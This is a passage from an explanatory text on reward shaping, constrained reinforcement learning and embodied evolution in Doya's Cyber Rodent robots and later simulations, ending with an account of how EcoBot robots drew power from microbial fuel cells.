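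In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be high when a pack is close and low when none is in sight. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Going back to the robot three steps from a pack, let the potential be 0.2 when the pack is far, 0.5 when it is near, 0.8 when the robot is touching it, and 0 once the robot has captured it. The steps then earn the following rewards:

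- From far to near, 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25.
- From near to touching, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22.
- From touching to capture, 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, plus the real reward of 1, which makes 0.2.

The robot now receives a reward for every step toward the pack. With α at 0.5, the estimates after one capture are 0.125, 0.11 and 0.1, so the robot already has a reason to approach a distant pack. It has a reason even before its first capture, because it receives 0.25 for its first step in the right direction.

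The robot can't gain reward by going in circles. If it moves from far to near and back again, it gains 0.25 and then loses 0.32, since 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32. With the second step discounted, the round trip earns 0.25 − 0.288 = −0.038. A detour on the way to the pack reduces the robot's return by the same amount with or without shaping. The direct path from the far position is worth 0.81 without shaping and 0.61 with it, while a path that wastes one step at the start is worth 0.729 without and 0.529 with it. Shaping lowers both by 0.2, the potential of the starting position, so the direct path is still better. Ng and his colleagues proved more generally that, under standard assumptions, the best behaviour with this kind of shaping is also the best behaviour without it.

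Elfwing also cites Eric Wiewiora's result that, for nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, a robot with potential-based shaping learns in the same way as one without it whose estimates start at Φ(s) instead of zero. In effect, the shaped robot starts with high estimates of future reward when a battery pack is in view.

The proof holds for any potential, so it does not determine which potentials to use. Elfwing let evolution set them, along with the learning settings. Evolution could make learning faster or slower but could not change which behaviour was best. *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) reports that 40 generations in simulation produced different reward functions for the sight of a battery pack and the sight of another robot.

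The evolved shaping seems to have replaced much of the random exploration used in ordinary reinforcement learning. The temperature τ soon evolved to zero, so the robots always took the action with the highest value. With the best shaping, they also needed less of the fading memory that carries a reward back to earlier steps. When Elfwing moved the evolved foraging settings from simulation to a real Cyber Rodent, the real robot learned about as well as the simulated one. He also tested the method in simulation on a standard problem in which a weak car has to get up a steep hill. The method improved early performance by a factor of more than 10 and settled on a reliable solution more than 60 times as fast.

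Shaping taught Elfwing's robots how to reach a battery pack, but they did not learn from their battery level how badly they needed one. According to Doya and Taniguchi, a separate small neural network received the battery level as an input and switched the robot between foraging and mating.

### Three robots in a walled arena

Evolution had more freedom in the next hardware experiment. In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) fixed the extrinsic rewards, which were directly linked to the robot's task or fitness, and let the intrinsic rewards evolve. The three extrinsic rewards were for avoiding collisions, recharging from a battery pack and mating. Intrinsic rewards, such as one for seeing a pack, helped only indirectly.

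Usually the extrinsic reward is the goal and the intrinsic reward is an aid to reaching it. Uchibe and Doya reversed this. Their robots maximised the intrinsic reward, and the extrinsic rewards set limits on how they could do so. Write g₁ for the average intrinsic reward that a robot earns with its current behaviour, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ for its average extrinsic rewards. The problem is then to

maximise g₁, subject to g₂ ≥ G₂, g₃ ≥ G₃ and g₄ ≥ G₄,

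where each G is a threshold that the researchers choose.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (Uchibe and Doya, 2009) describes the learning method. It directly adjusts the numbers that determine the robot's behaviour, without working out which action has the highest value. While the robot is above every extrinsic-reward threshold, the program changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises the intrinsic reward fastest. When the robot reaches a threshold, the program removes the part of the change that would affect that extrinsic reward and keeps the rest. If the robot has fallen below a threshold, a further correction pushes it back up.

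Uchibe and Doya compared three methods of learning from several rewards in a simulation with three situations and three actions. The first method maximised the sum of all the rewards. One action earned 2 in intrinsic reward and 1, −1 and 0 in the three extrinsic rewards, for a total of 2, so the program learned to take it even though doing so violated the second constraint. This method earned the most intrinsic reward of the three. The constrained method met all three thresholds early in training and then gradually raised the intrinsic reward. The third method followed the intrinsic reward when all the constraints held and otherwise worked on a constraint that didn't. It met the thresholds more slowly and hardly improved the intrinsic reward.

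In another simulation, the thresholds changed the behaviour that the same intrinsic reward produced. A robot arm with two joints earned intrinsic reward for being close to any of four objects. Without constraints, it learned to touch whatever was nearby. With an extrinsic reward that penalised touching a star-shaped object, and a threshold of zero, the arm took about 1,000 attempts to learn to avoid the star. With the threshold raised to 0.5, the arm could only meet it by touching a square object that carried a positive reward, and in time it touched almost nothing else.

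For the hardware experiment, Uchibe and Doya put three real Cyber Rodents in a walled area of 6 by 5 metres with four obstacles and many battery packs. The robots learned as they drove, and passed on their intrinsic reward functions when they mated. The researchers counted the packs each robot captured in each ten-minute period. All three robots were foraging after about 130 minutes, and Uchibe and Doya report that this was enough for them to keep surviving in that arena. The robots took longer to learn to avoid obstacles than in the group's earlier studies, which the researchers attribute to the slow learning method. Evolution produced intrinsic rewards for the sight of packs and of other robots, which encouraged the robots to approach them.

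A robot without constraints "just wandered in the environment", and Uchibe and Doya comment that maximising the intrinsic reward alone has no meaning from an experimenter's viewpoint. Suppose evolution produces an intrinsic reward of 1 for every second that a pack is in view. A robot that parks in front of a pack gets 1 a second, while one that forages gets perhaps 0.6, because it loses sight of packs while turning or catching one. Without constraints, the learning program should therefore teach the robot to park. If a constraint requires at least three captures every ten minutes, the robot can no longer just park, and the program has to look for the best behaviour among those that catch enough packs. The reward for seeing packs is then useful, because a robot that keeps packs in view will usually catch more of them.

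The proof by Ng and his colleagues guarantees that shaping will not change the best way of earning the original reward, but it does not apply here because the original rewards are not part of what the robot maximises. Evolution could produce any intrinsic reward, including one for staring at a wall, and only the constraints would keep the robot from acting on it. Evolution did favour useful rewards, since a robot had to mate to pass on its genotype. But it was Uchibe and Doya, not the robots, who determined that battery packs were worth having, by writing this into the extrinsic rewards. The robots then found a way of looking for packs that satisfied those rewards.

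Meeting the constraints also doesn't guarantee that a robot keeps running. An earlier version of the experiment, *Finding Exploratory Rewards by Embodied Evolution and Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2007), modelled the biological constraints as averages, and a robot can meet an average and still run out of charge between two captures. To guard against this, the researchers would need to set the threshold well above the robot's average need, or the robot would need to take its current charge into account.

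### Did the packs power the motors?

Accounts of the project often describe the robots as recharging, surviving and foraging, but these words could refer either to the charge that powers the robots or to an energy counter. The hardware was certainly meant to supply the former. Elfwing describes the ability to recharge from external battery packs as one of the robot's two main features, and says that, as far as the group knew, these were the first autonomous robots to survive by recharging and to evolve by local communication. He contrasts them with the cable-powered Khepera and with robots in an earlier study that drew power from an electrified floor.

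The evidence that the robots really charged from the packs is strongest for a colony of four that Doya and Uchibe described in 2005. Elfwing says that this colony sustained itself for hours, and elsewhere he cites the same paper for the idea of programming the recharging in advance. The robots therefore seem to have charged from their packs using a routine the researchers had written, though they did learn how to reach a pack. In the learning trials that Doya describes, the robot received a reward when it caught a pack and recharged itself, which also suggests real charging, but he gives no figures for the battery.

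Elfwing's own experiments are harder to interpret. In one, he evolved controllers in simulation for 40 generations and then on three real robots for about 10 more. Each robot hosted several virtual agents, which took turns controlling it. A neural network received the agent's "internal battery level" and determined how long the agent should recharge after catching a pack. Elfwing does not say whether these levels were counters or real readings. Each robot has only one internal battery, so they must have been counters if each agent had its own level. They could have been real readings only if each agent took over the battery as the last one had left it.

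However, his conclusion lists keeping the robots' internal batteries charged for a long time as one of two big obstacles to running his full system of evolution and learning on the real robots. He says that programming the recharging in advance would be the simplest solution but not an ideal one, because in a study of biological constraints the robots should learn or evolve this for themselves. The project was then developing a second generation of robots, partly to make it easier to monitor the internal battery and control the charging. As of 2007, the Cyber Rodents could take energy from a pack, but nobody had shown them learning to keep themselves charged on real batteries for long.

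It is unclear whether the battery packs captured in the 2008 experiment powered the robots. Uchibe and Doya count recharging from battery packs among the extrinsic rewards and say that the robots caught enough packs to survive. Both statements would be true if the packs ran the motors, but also if each capture only added to a counter and the robots had another source of power. *Evolution of rewards and learning mechanisms in Cyber Rodents*, a 2011 book chapter on the same method, also lists recharging as a reward and is equally ambiguous. The robots took 130 minutes to learn foraging, and whatever kept them running until they could forage reliably may have been a long-lasting battery, a few lucky captures or a person with a charger. A record of the battery's voltage before and after a capture would settle the question.

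Whether the battery packs delivered any current makes little difference to what the experiments showed about learning. Sarsa uses the reward for a capture in the same way in both cases, and a shaping reward speeds up learning just as much. But the difference matters for the claim that the robots faced the same constraint of self-preservation as animals, since a counter gives a robot no physical need for energy.

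Doya's group later built two-wheeled robots around smartphones. The robots charged from wireless bases and passed on their genes by showing each other QR codes on their screens. The Adaptive Systems Group, which Doya leads at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reports on its project page that it is redesigning the hardware to run more reliably and manage energy better.

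## How Cyber Rodents mated and evolved under an energy limit

Doya and Uchibe wanted the Cyber Rodents to reproduce as well as survive, so they used embodied evolution. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) defines the method by three features: the robots select controllers themselves using local information, they evolve while doing their ordinary work, and many evolve at once in the same environment.

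Watson, Ficici and Pollack introduced the method with eight small robots that evolved to steer toward a light. As Elfwing describes it, each robot had a neural network with only four connection weights, which it broadcast to any robot in range. A robot that did well at the task broadcast more often and accepted fewer weights from others. The robots did not have to look for mates, and an electrified floor powered them. Elfwing wanted the Cyber Rodents to search for both partners and energy. He also wanted their success to depend on surviving and having offspring, rather than on a task the researchers had picked.

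### Twenty individuals in one body

The project had four robots, too few for an evolving population, so Elfwing had virtual individuals take turns controlling each one. Every robot had 20 individuals, each with its own genotype and energy counter. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) describes a version with four simulated robots. An individual had three turns of 400 steps each. A step took 240 milliseconds, so a turn lasted 96 seconds and a whole life lasted 288 seconds. The program drew the order of turns at random, so an individual met different others each time.

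Life and reproduction went as follows:

1. An individual's energy counter fell by a fixed amount at every step and rose when it captured an energy source, up to a maximum. If the counter reached zero, the program deleted the individual, and the robot drove on under the next one.
2. To mate, two robots had to face each other within a metre, because each had its infrared port at the front. They then exchanged genotypes.
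3. For each of the two individuals, the program decided at random whether it had offspring. The chance rose in a straight line with the individual's energy level.
4. An individual that succeeded added two new genotypes to the pool inside its own robot. The program sometimes mixed the parents' genes and made small random changes.
5. When all 20 individuals in a robot had lived out their time or died, the program picked 20 genotypes at random from the pool to be the next generation.

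The program does not compute a fitness score at any of these steps, but selection still occurs because individuals with more offspring have more genotypes in the pool. If 40 of the 400 genotypes in a pool descend from one individual, that individual can expect two of the next 20 places on average, while an individual with 10 can expect half a place.

The scheme also makes energy and mating trade off against each other. Suppose the chance of offspring equals the fraction of the counter that is full, and write E for an individual's average level when it mates, E′ for its partners' average level, and N for the number of times it mates. Each mating can add a copy of its genotype to its own robot's pool, with chance E, and another to its partner's pool, with chance E′. Over its life it can expect

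F = N(E + E′)

offspring. An individual that mates 10 times at 0.8 with partners at 0.6 can expect 14. It can raise E by spending more time on energy sources, or N by spending more time on partners, but its 288 seconds have to cover both. It has no way to pick partners with a high E′, because it cannot sense how much energy another robot has.

### How it compared with central selection

In the group's first version, from 2005, the robots still used a score, which estimated how many battery packs an individual would catch. Two mating individuals exchanged genotypes and scores, and each kept the genotype of the best partner it had met. Elfwing compared this with ordinary evolution, in which a central computer ranked all individuals by the packs they caught. The centrally selected population caught more packs but mated less often. We would expect this, since mating didn't affect the central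 ranking, while in the other population an individual that seldom mated left few copies of its genotype however many packs it caught.

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, replaced the exchange of scores with the energy level, as in the steps above. In simulation, the new scheme performed about as well as central selection, and better in the early generations. This is a good result because the central computer can compare every individual, whereas under the new scheme an individual's success depends on whom it happens to meet and on two random draws. Energy at the moment of mating seems to have been a good enough sign of how well an individual foraged.

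The group then moved the best genotypes from simulation to two real Cyber Rodents. Under the same conditions, the real robots learned to forage and mate about as well as the simulated ones. This tested only the results of evolution, which had taken place in simulation. The 2005 version did evolve briefly on three real robots, and the average number of captures rose significantly on all of them.

Along with the batteries, time was Elfwing's main obstacle to running the full system on real robots. With 20 individuals living 288 seconds each, a robot needs 96 minutes for one generation. A run of 1,000 generations, as in Elfwing and Doya's 2014 work, would take 67 days of nonstop driving, and their 70 runs would take nearly 13 years. Embodied evolution, as Bredeche and colleagues define it, happens while robots work, so most of the Cyber Rodent results come from simulations of it.

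### What the 51 genes set

A genotype in the 2014 version consisted of 51 numbers:

| Genes | What they set |
|---|---|
| 5 | The switch that chooses between foraging and mating |
| 42 | The shaping rewards for foraging, waiting and mating |
| 4 | Settings of the learning method, such as the learning rate |

The genes did not specify how a robot should drive. Each robot learned from scratch to forage, wait for a partner and mate, using Sarsa with tile coding, and its offspring did not inherit what it had learned. In the last generations, a few individuals still caught nothing and never mated, usually because they got stuck in a corner and did not learn how to get out.

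Mating is harder to learn than foraging because the other robot moves too. Elfwing at first concluded that each robot had to repeat an action for several steps so that its partner could predict it. He later found this unnecessary after switching from Q-learning to Sarsa and, more importantly, using a finer tile coding. The 42 shaping genes made a large difference to how robots learned to mate. Elfwing and Doya found that when a population's matings took one step (240 milliseconds) less on average, its individuals had about one more offspring each.

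Capturing an energy source always gives a reward of 1, so an individual with little energy and one with plenty would drive to a source in the same way if they had the same experience. An exchange of genotypes also gives a reward of 1, even if the individual has so little energy that it will probably have no offspring from the exchange. The energy level therefore affects a robot's behaviour only through the switch.

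### The energy level at which a robot seeks a mate

The switch is the simplest possible neural network, a weighted sum of five inputs:

y = w₁ + w₂E + w₃s + w₄t + w₅f.

E is the robot's energy level. The inputs s, t and f measure how close the nearest energy source, tail-lamp and face are. Each is between 0 and 1, larger for nearer things, or −1 if the robot sees none. A Cyber Rodent has a green lamp at its tail and a red one on its face, so other robots can tell its front from its back by camera. If y is above zero, the robot selects mating, and otherwise it forages. A robot that selects mating approaches a face if it sees one. If it sees only a tail-lamp, it follows the lamp and waits for the other robot to turn round.

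The interesting case is a robot that sees an energy source and a tail-lamp but no face. Setting f to −1 and solving y > 0 for E, with w₂ positive, shows that the robot waits for a partner if

E > (w₅ − w₁ − w₃s − w₄t) / w₂.

The right-hand side is the robot's energy threshold. For example, with the invented weights w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 1, w₃ = 0.2, w₄ = 0.5 and w₅ = 1.6, the threshold is 0.8 − 0.2s − 0.5t, which has these values at the extremes of s and t.

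| | Tail-lamp very near (t = 1) | Tail-lamp at the edge of view (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy source very near (s = 1) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Energy source at the edge of view (s = 0) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With an energy level of 0.5, this robot would follow a nearby tail-lamp but would leave a distant one and go for the energy source. It would always forage if it saw only an energy source, because y would be at most −0.1, and always try to mate if it saw only a face, because y would be at least 0.1. Elfwing and Doya found the same two responses in almost all individuals in the final 20 generations.

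Changing a single gene can remove the waiting. If w₅ rises from 1.6 to 2.5, the threshold becomes 1.7 − 0.2s − 0.5t, which is never below 1. The energy level cannot exceed 1, so the robot always chooses the energy source over the tail-lamp. It still mates with any robot whose face it sees.

Cue times deficit multiplies a need by the nearness of what would meet it, whereas this rule adds its terms, and evolution can give any of them either sign. In the example, a nearby energy source makes the robot more willing to wait, but under cue times deficit a nearby charger makes the robot more likely to recharge. Some of the evolved robots did behave like the example and waited only if they had plenty of energy and a source was close. Perhaps waiting did them little harm because they could feed straight afterwards.

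### Foragers and trackers

Elfwing and Doya put four simulated robots in an arena 2.5 metres square and varied the number of energy sources from 4 to 16 in steps of two. Each captured source reappeared at random somewhere else. After mating, a robot's tail-lamp stayed off and it could not select mating again until it had captured a source or some time had passed. Elfwing and Doya did ten runs of 1,000 generations at each of the seven densities.

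Elfwing and Doya classified individuals by their average energy threshold over 676 combinations of distances to a source and a tail-lamp. The example robot above would average 0.45. Individuals with averages at or near 1 were foragers, which never waited, and those with lower averages were trackers, which followed a tail-lamp when they had enough energy. Of the 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 contained a mixture of distinct types. At four of the seven densities, a mixed population had the most offspring.

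In the 2014 account, a forager with little energy would still mate with a robot that happened to face it, because its threshold of 1 applied only to waiting for a mate. Doya and Taniguchi later summarised foragers as mating only when fully charged, which does not match that account.

In the best population that evolved with four sources, foragers spent 77.5 per cent of their lives foraging and 0.6 per cent waiting, while trackers spent 57.6 per cent foraging and 21.5 per cent waiting. The foragers had slightly more energy when they mated, on average 0.81 of the maximum against 0.77 for the trackers.

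In nature, the more successful of two types usually replaces the other, so biologists look for a special reason when both persist. To find the reason here, Elfwing and Doya mixed foragers and trackers from this population in fixed proportions and ran each mixture 100 times. Without trackers, foragers mated about 10 times each. This rose to almost 13 as the share of trackers rose to seven in eight, because trackers followed the foragers and were ready to mate when they turned round. Trackers mated 12 to 13 times in every mixture.

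In a population of only foragers, the formula for F gives each individual 10 × (0.81 + 0.81) = 16.2 offspring, which matches what Elfwing and Doya measured. A rare tracker among foragers can expect about 12 × (0.77 + 0.81) = 19.0, so trackers spread. When seven in eight individuals are trackers, both types mate about 13 times, but foragers have more energy and so more offspring, about 13 × (0.81 + 0.77) = 20.5 against 13 × (0.77 + 0.77) = 20.0 for trackers. Foragers then spread. Elfwing and Doya found that the two types do equally well when about 25 per cent of the population are foragers. If chance moves the population away from this mixture, the type that has become rarer than in the mixture has more offspring, which brings the population back. Biologists call such a mixture evolutionarily stable.

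The pull toward the stable mixture is weak when foragers are rare. If each type's share grows in proportion to its offspring, foragers at 12.5 per cent of the population would rise to about 12.8 per cent in a generation, while trackers at 12.5 per cent would rise to about 14.3 per cent. The stable mixture of one forager to three trackers also matches the group size, since a group of four would have one forager and three trackers adjusting to its movements. The figure of 25 per cent foragers comes from one population in groups of four, so we should not expect it to hold for larger groups.

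Elfwing and Doya call the forager a cheater because it leaves the work of arranging a mating to others. The trackers in this population had split into 46 strong trackers, with a typical threshold of 0.22, and 24 weak ones, with a typical threshold of 0.48. The two stable mixtures of foragers, strong trackers and weak trackers averaged 19.1 and 19.3 offspring, fewer than the 19.7 averaged by a population of strong trackers alone. Foragers persisted because each one did well for itself, although their presence left the others with fewer offspring.

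The result also depended on how the program mixed genes. It recombined two parents' genotypes only 10 per cent of the time, cutting them at one of 50 possible places chosen at random. Only 4 of those places lie within the five switch genes, so an offspring had a chance of 0.1 × 4/50, or 0.8 per cent, of getting switch genes from both parents. Elfwing and Doya point out that more frequent mixing would have made it difficult or impossible for two distinct types to persist.

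They also suggest that such a split could be an early step toward separate sexes, since every individual in their colony could play either role. In an earlier simulation, Rold and colleagues defined males and females in advance. The males ate whatever they found while looking for mates, like the foragers, and the females waited, like the trackers.

### Why the number of energy sources made no visible difference

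Elfwing and Doya varied the number of energy sources to see whether scarcity would favour one mating strategy. With more sources, the Cyber Rodents had more energy when they mated and therefore more offspring. However, the researchers found no clear effect on whether forager, tracker or mixed populations evolved.

Scarcity did not decide the outcome within the range tested. Runs at the same density could end with different strategies, so chance in the early generations, or the order in which mutations appeared, probably mattered more.

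The experiment does not rule out the possibility that scarcity matters, because with ten runs at each density it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 40 per cent of populations became foragers at one density and 60 per cent at another, we would expect about four forager populations in one set of ten runs and six in the other, and a difference of that size often arises by chance.

A bigger problem is that energy was probably never very scarce. In the population discussed above, which evolved with the fewest sources, individuals still had about four-fifths of the maximum energy when they mated. Captured sources reappeared immediately, so there were always four to find. Testing whether hunger changes how robots mate would require a setting in which many individuals nearly run out of energy, for example with one source for four robots or with sources that take time to return.

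### Letting evolution decide that food is good

In the Cyber Rodent experiments, the researchers fixed the reward for a capture. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) instead let evolution set the reward for food. They simulated circular agents that push themselves around a flat arena and eat by touching food with their front. The study used no physical robots, and energy was only a number in the simulation.

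The agents do not mate or live in generations of fixed size. At every step, each agent has some chance of dying, which is higher when its energy is low and rises steeply with age. It also has some chance of producing a child, which rises with its energy. The child takes 40 per cent of its parent's energy. An item of food supplies 1 unit, and living and moving use 0.002 to 0.003 units a step, so each item sustains an agent for roughly 330 to 500 steps. The number of agents rises and falls with the food supply.

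An agent inherits two numbers from its parent, with small random changes and an occasional large one. At each step its reward is

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|,

where n is the number of food items it has just eaten and |a| is how hard it is pushing. The weights w_food and w_act are the inherited numbers, and they start close to zero, so in the first generation food is worth almost nothing to the agents. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and learns to earn whatever its inherited weights reward. As with the Cyber Rodents, food pays the same to a full agent as to a starving one. But energy is one of the inputs to the network that controls its movements, so an agent can learn to move differently when it is low.

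After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in almost all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. Kanagawa and Doya also simulated the weights changing by random mutation alone, which spread them in every direction, so selection must have pushed the food weight up. Agents that happened to find food rewarding learned to eat more, lived longer and had more children. The designers didn't specify that food was rewarding, but they did decide that food supplies energy and that energy governs birth and death.

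The weight for movement was less predictable. Kanagawa and Doya expected a small negative value, which would act like fatigue and save energy, and they found this in one of three runs. In the other two, the weight became strongly positive. They suggest that a reward for moving helps a newborn agent because it encourages exploration before the agent has ever eaten, although it makes an experienced forager waste energy.

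Food density affected evolution in this study. With the same food supply in a smaller arena, agents lived about 121,000 steps on average, compared with about 6,300 in the standard arena, and their food weights stayed slightly positive and rarely became large. Kanagawa and Doya think food was so easy to get in the smaller arena that agents did well whatever their weights. In a larger arena, the food weights evolved much as in the standard one, and the movement weights were slightly lower. This does not contradict the 2014 result, because the two studies measured different things and only the later one included a setting that was clearly too easy.

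An energy limit can also be too strict for a population to survive. When basic energy consumption was 50 per cent above the standard level, the agents died out in 30 per cent of runs within about a million steps. Doubling basic consumption wiped them out in 90 per cent of runs, and doubling the energy used for movement wiped them out in every run. Kanagawa and Doya chose settings at which no population died out, so their results describe evolution under a limit adjusted to let the agents survive.

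A further experiment added a second food that either supplied little energy or took energy away. The evolved reward for the poor food varied widely between runs, from negative to positive. The reward for the poisonous food was positive in most runs, so agents were rewarded for eating something that harmed them, but their lineages survived. As long as an agent valued normal food more, the mistake seems to have done too little harm for selection to remove it. A reward that evolved under pressure to survive can therefore still lead an agent toward things that are bad for it.

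### Predators and the evolution of fear

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) extended the simulation to two species. Prey eat food, and predators eat prey and gain 60 per cent of the prey's energy. Each agent also inherits separate reward weights for seeing predators and seeing prey. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative weight for predators "fear". Inheriting fear is useful because an animal cannot learn from being eaten. For example, if a prey agent has a weight of −20 and a predator is close enough to give a sensor reading of 0.8, the agent loses 1.6 in reward at every step, because the formula scales visual rewards by a tenth.

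Fear of predators dominated among the prey in three of the five standard runs. In the other two, most prey had a positive weight for predators and a strongly positive weight for one another. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to grouping, which they say protected the prey well enough to replace individual flight. In one run, the prey split into two lineages from about five million steps. One stayed in larger groups, while members of the other were more often alone and turned away more strongly from nearby predators. The more solitary lineage outnumbered the other after eight or nine million steps.

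Food and fear interacted in a way that is hard to guess in advance. When food grew back faster, there were fewer prey on average, because the extra food ended up supporting more predators:

| Food items returning per 10 steps | Average prey | Average predators |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 375 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 349 | 23.1 |
| 6 | 342 | 25.4 |

Fear was less common when food was most plentiful, even though there were more predators. Prey avoided one another more when food was short, presumably because they competed for it. For these comparisons, Kanagawa and Doya excluded runs in which a species died out, which left 5 of 13 runs at the highest food supply. In most runs, the predators with the largest mouths evolved a negative reward for eating. In one excluded run, the predators had high rewards for eating and for seeing prey, ate most of the prey within two million steps, and then starved.

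To find out whether any danger would produce fear, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent on contact. The weight for the sight of a pit became positive in all five runs that they analysed. Food had collected around the pits, probably because agents had eaten most of it elsewhere, so approaching them was risky but worthwhile, and many agents died there. They conclude that predators have a special role in the evolution of fear. But unlike the predators, the pits did not chase agents, did not always kill with a single touch, and had food beside them. To separate these explanations, one could keep food away from the pits or make a single touch fatal.

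## How EcoBots turned food into electricity

The agents in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations gained energy the moment they touched food. A real robot must first turn the food into electricity, using equipment that is heavy and slow. Between 2000 and 2015, a few engineers built robots that ran on sugar, rotten fruit, dead flies or sewage. Most of them worked in Bristol, where Walter had built his tortoises half a century earlier.

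A robot that runs on food has to find the food and get energy out of it. The two earliest robots each solved only one of these problems.

### The gastrobot and the slug hunter

In 2000 Stuart Wilkinson, an engineer at the University of South Florida, built Gastronome, a sugar-powered robot nicknamed Chew-Chew. He called such machines gastrobots. According to *Energy Autonomy*, a page by the University of the West of England group in Bristol that later built the EcoBots, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* broke down refined sugar. An added chemical carried electrons from the bacteria to fuel cells, which charged nickel-cadmium batteries. Gastronome did not look for its sugar. Because a charged battery can drive a robot for a while by itself, it is also hard to tell from Gastronome's movement alone how much the sugar contributed.

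The Bristol group started with SlugBot, a robot meant to catch slugs in farm fields at night. The environmental news site edie reports that the group chose slugs because they are a major pest, are easy to catch and have no hard shell or skeleton. The robot could pick them out under red light, which makes slugs look brighter and vegetation darker. It would carry its catch to a digester at a fixed station, where microbes would turn the slugs into biogas. A fuel cell would use the methane in this gas to charge a battery pack, and the robot would return to recharge from it.

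SlugBot could identify and pick up slugs, but there is no sign that slugs ever powered it. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* calls it "ultimately unsuccessful" and suggests that the group might have dropped the subject if one member had not read a paper about microbial fuel cells, which were then fairly new to engineers.

These cells are small enough for a robot to carry. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) compares carrying the digester with keeping it at a fixed station. A robot that relies on a fixed digester can forage only as far as it can travel and return on one charge. Carrying the digester lets the robot go wherever there is food, but adds weight. EcoBot-II, the robot in that paper, weighed 780 grams with its fuel cells, of which its body, motors and circuits made up 140 grams.

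### From food to current

A microbial fuel cell has two compartments with a membrane between them. One contains water, food, bacteria and an electrode called the anode. The other contains a second electrode, called the cathode. A wire outside the cell connects the two electrodes.

Bacteria get energy by breaking down food, as we do. The process strips electrons from the food, and the bacteria have to pass these electrons on to something. With oxygen present, many of them would use that. The anode compartment has no oxygen, so the electrons end up on the anode. For glucose, a simple sugar, the complete reaction on this side is

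C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6H₂O → 6CO₂ + 24H⁺ + 24e⁻,

where e⁻ is an electron and H⁺ is a hydrogen atom that has lost its electron, also called a proton. The protons cross the membrane to the cathode. The electrons take the wire, and on the way they can turn a motor. At the cathode, electrons and protons combine with oxygen from the air to form water:

6O₂ + 24H⁺ + 24e⁻ → 12H₂O.

Together, these reactions do what an animal's body does when it uses oxygen to break down sugar. The fuel cell keeps the two reactions apart, so the electrons can reach the oxygen only through the wire.

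The method is about a century old. In *Artificial Metabolism*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman trace it to Michael Potter, who built a fuel cell with *E. coli* and platinum electrodes in 1910. These cells produce very little power. In EcoBot-II, each averaged about 20 microwatts, roughly a thousandth of what a small indicator light uses.

Much of the energy is lost because the cells work at a low voltage. Ieropoulos and his colleagues put the difference in electrical potential between oxygen and NADH, the molecule that carries electrons inside the bacterium, at 1.14 volts, but a cell in EcoBot-II worked at about 0.35 volts. An electron that completes the circuit therefore delivers less than a third of the energy that this difference would allow. Many electrons don't complete the circuit, because the bacteria use much of the food to maintain themselves and grow.

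*Energetically Autonomous Robots*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, describes three ways to overcome the difficulty of getting electrons out of the bacteria. Engineers can add a mediator, a chemical that enters a bacterium, picks up an electron and releases it at the anode, but mediators break down after three or four weeks and some are toxic. Some bacteria instead pass electrons to sulphate in the water, turning it into sulphide, which gives up the electrons at the anode. These bacteria make their own mediator as long as they have sulphate. Other bacteria, such as *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, attach to the anode in a thin layer and pass electrons to it directly. This suits a robot that flushes out its own waste, because the attached bacteria stay behind when the liquid leaves.

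### EcoBot-I, which ran on sugar

The group built EcoBot-I in 2002. It was a disc of lightweight plastic 22 centimetres across and weighed 960 grams in total. It had eight fuel cells containing *E. coli*, six capacitors to store the electricity, two motors and two light sensors, but no battery. Ieropoulos and his colleagues describe it as the first robot to run directly and entirely on power from bacteria.

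The fuel cells could not power the motors continuously, so they charged the capacitors until the voltage reached an upper threshold. A circuit then released the energy to the motors, and the light sensors steered the robot towards a lamp. When the voltage fell to a lower threshold, the circuit cut off the motors, and the robot stayed still while the capacitors recharged. The group called this stop-and-go movement pulsed behaviour. In *Imitating Metabolism*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and Melhuish (2003) report that they ran the robot from a starting point to the light seven times. They give its energy output as about 37 joules and its efficiency as 1.56 per cent, and say it was more efficient and more compact than Gastronome.

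The group fed EcoBot-I by hand. The bacteria's acid waste builds up in a closed cell, and The Engineer reports that EcoBot-I's by-products eventually poisoned it. Two chemicals in the cells also ran down, and a robot out in the world could not replace them. One was the mediator. The other was ferricyanide, which accepts electrons at the cathode in place of air until it has all reacted.

The group made a cell last about ten days instead of one, with about the same power output, by adding salt and an amino acid and reducing the sugar. Too much sugar can inhibit the bacteria, so a robot powered by these cells would have to avoid overfeeding them.

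### What EcoBot-II could run on

EcoBot-II, from 2004, no longer needed an added mediator or a cathode chemical, the two supplies that ran down in EcoBot-I. Its bacteria came from a sewage works near Bristol. Sewage sludge contains many species, which together can digest many foods, and some of them make their own mediator or pass electrons straight to the anode. Its cathodes were open to the air and used oxygen in place of the chemical.

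To choose a food, Melhuish and colleagues fed single fuel cells on eight purified substances for seven weeks. Chitin, the material of insect and crab shells, gave the most power, at 33 microwatts, table sugar gave 22, and starch gave the least, at 10. They then compared purified chitin with two natural sources of it. Prawn shells gave 43 microwatts, whole dead flies 39, and purified chitin only 16, about half its earlier result. Because power varied this much between experiments, we can compare only foods tested in the same experiment. The bacteria could clearly digest an unprocessed fly, so a robot would not have to grind or purify it.

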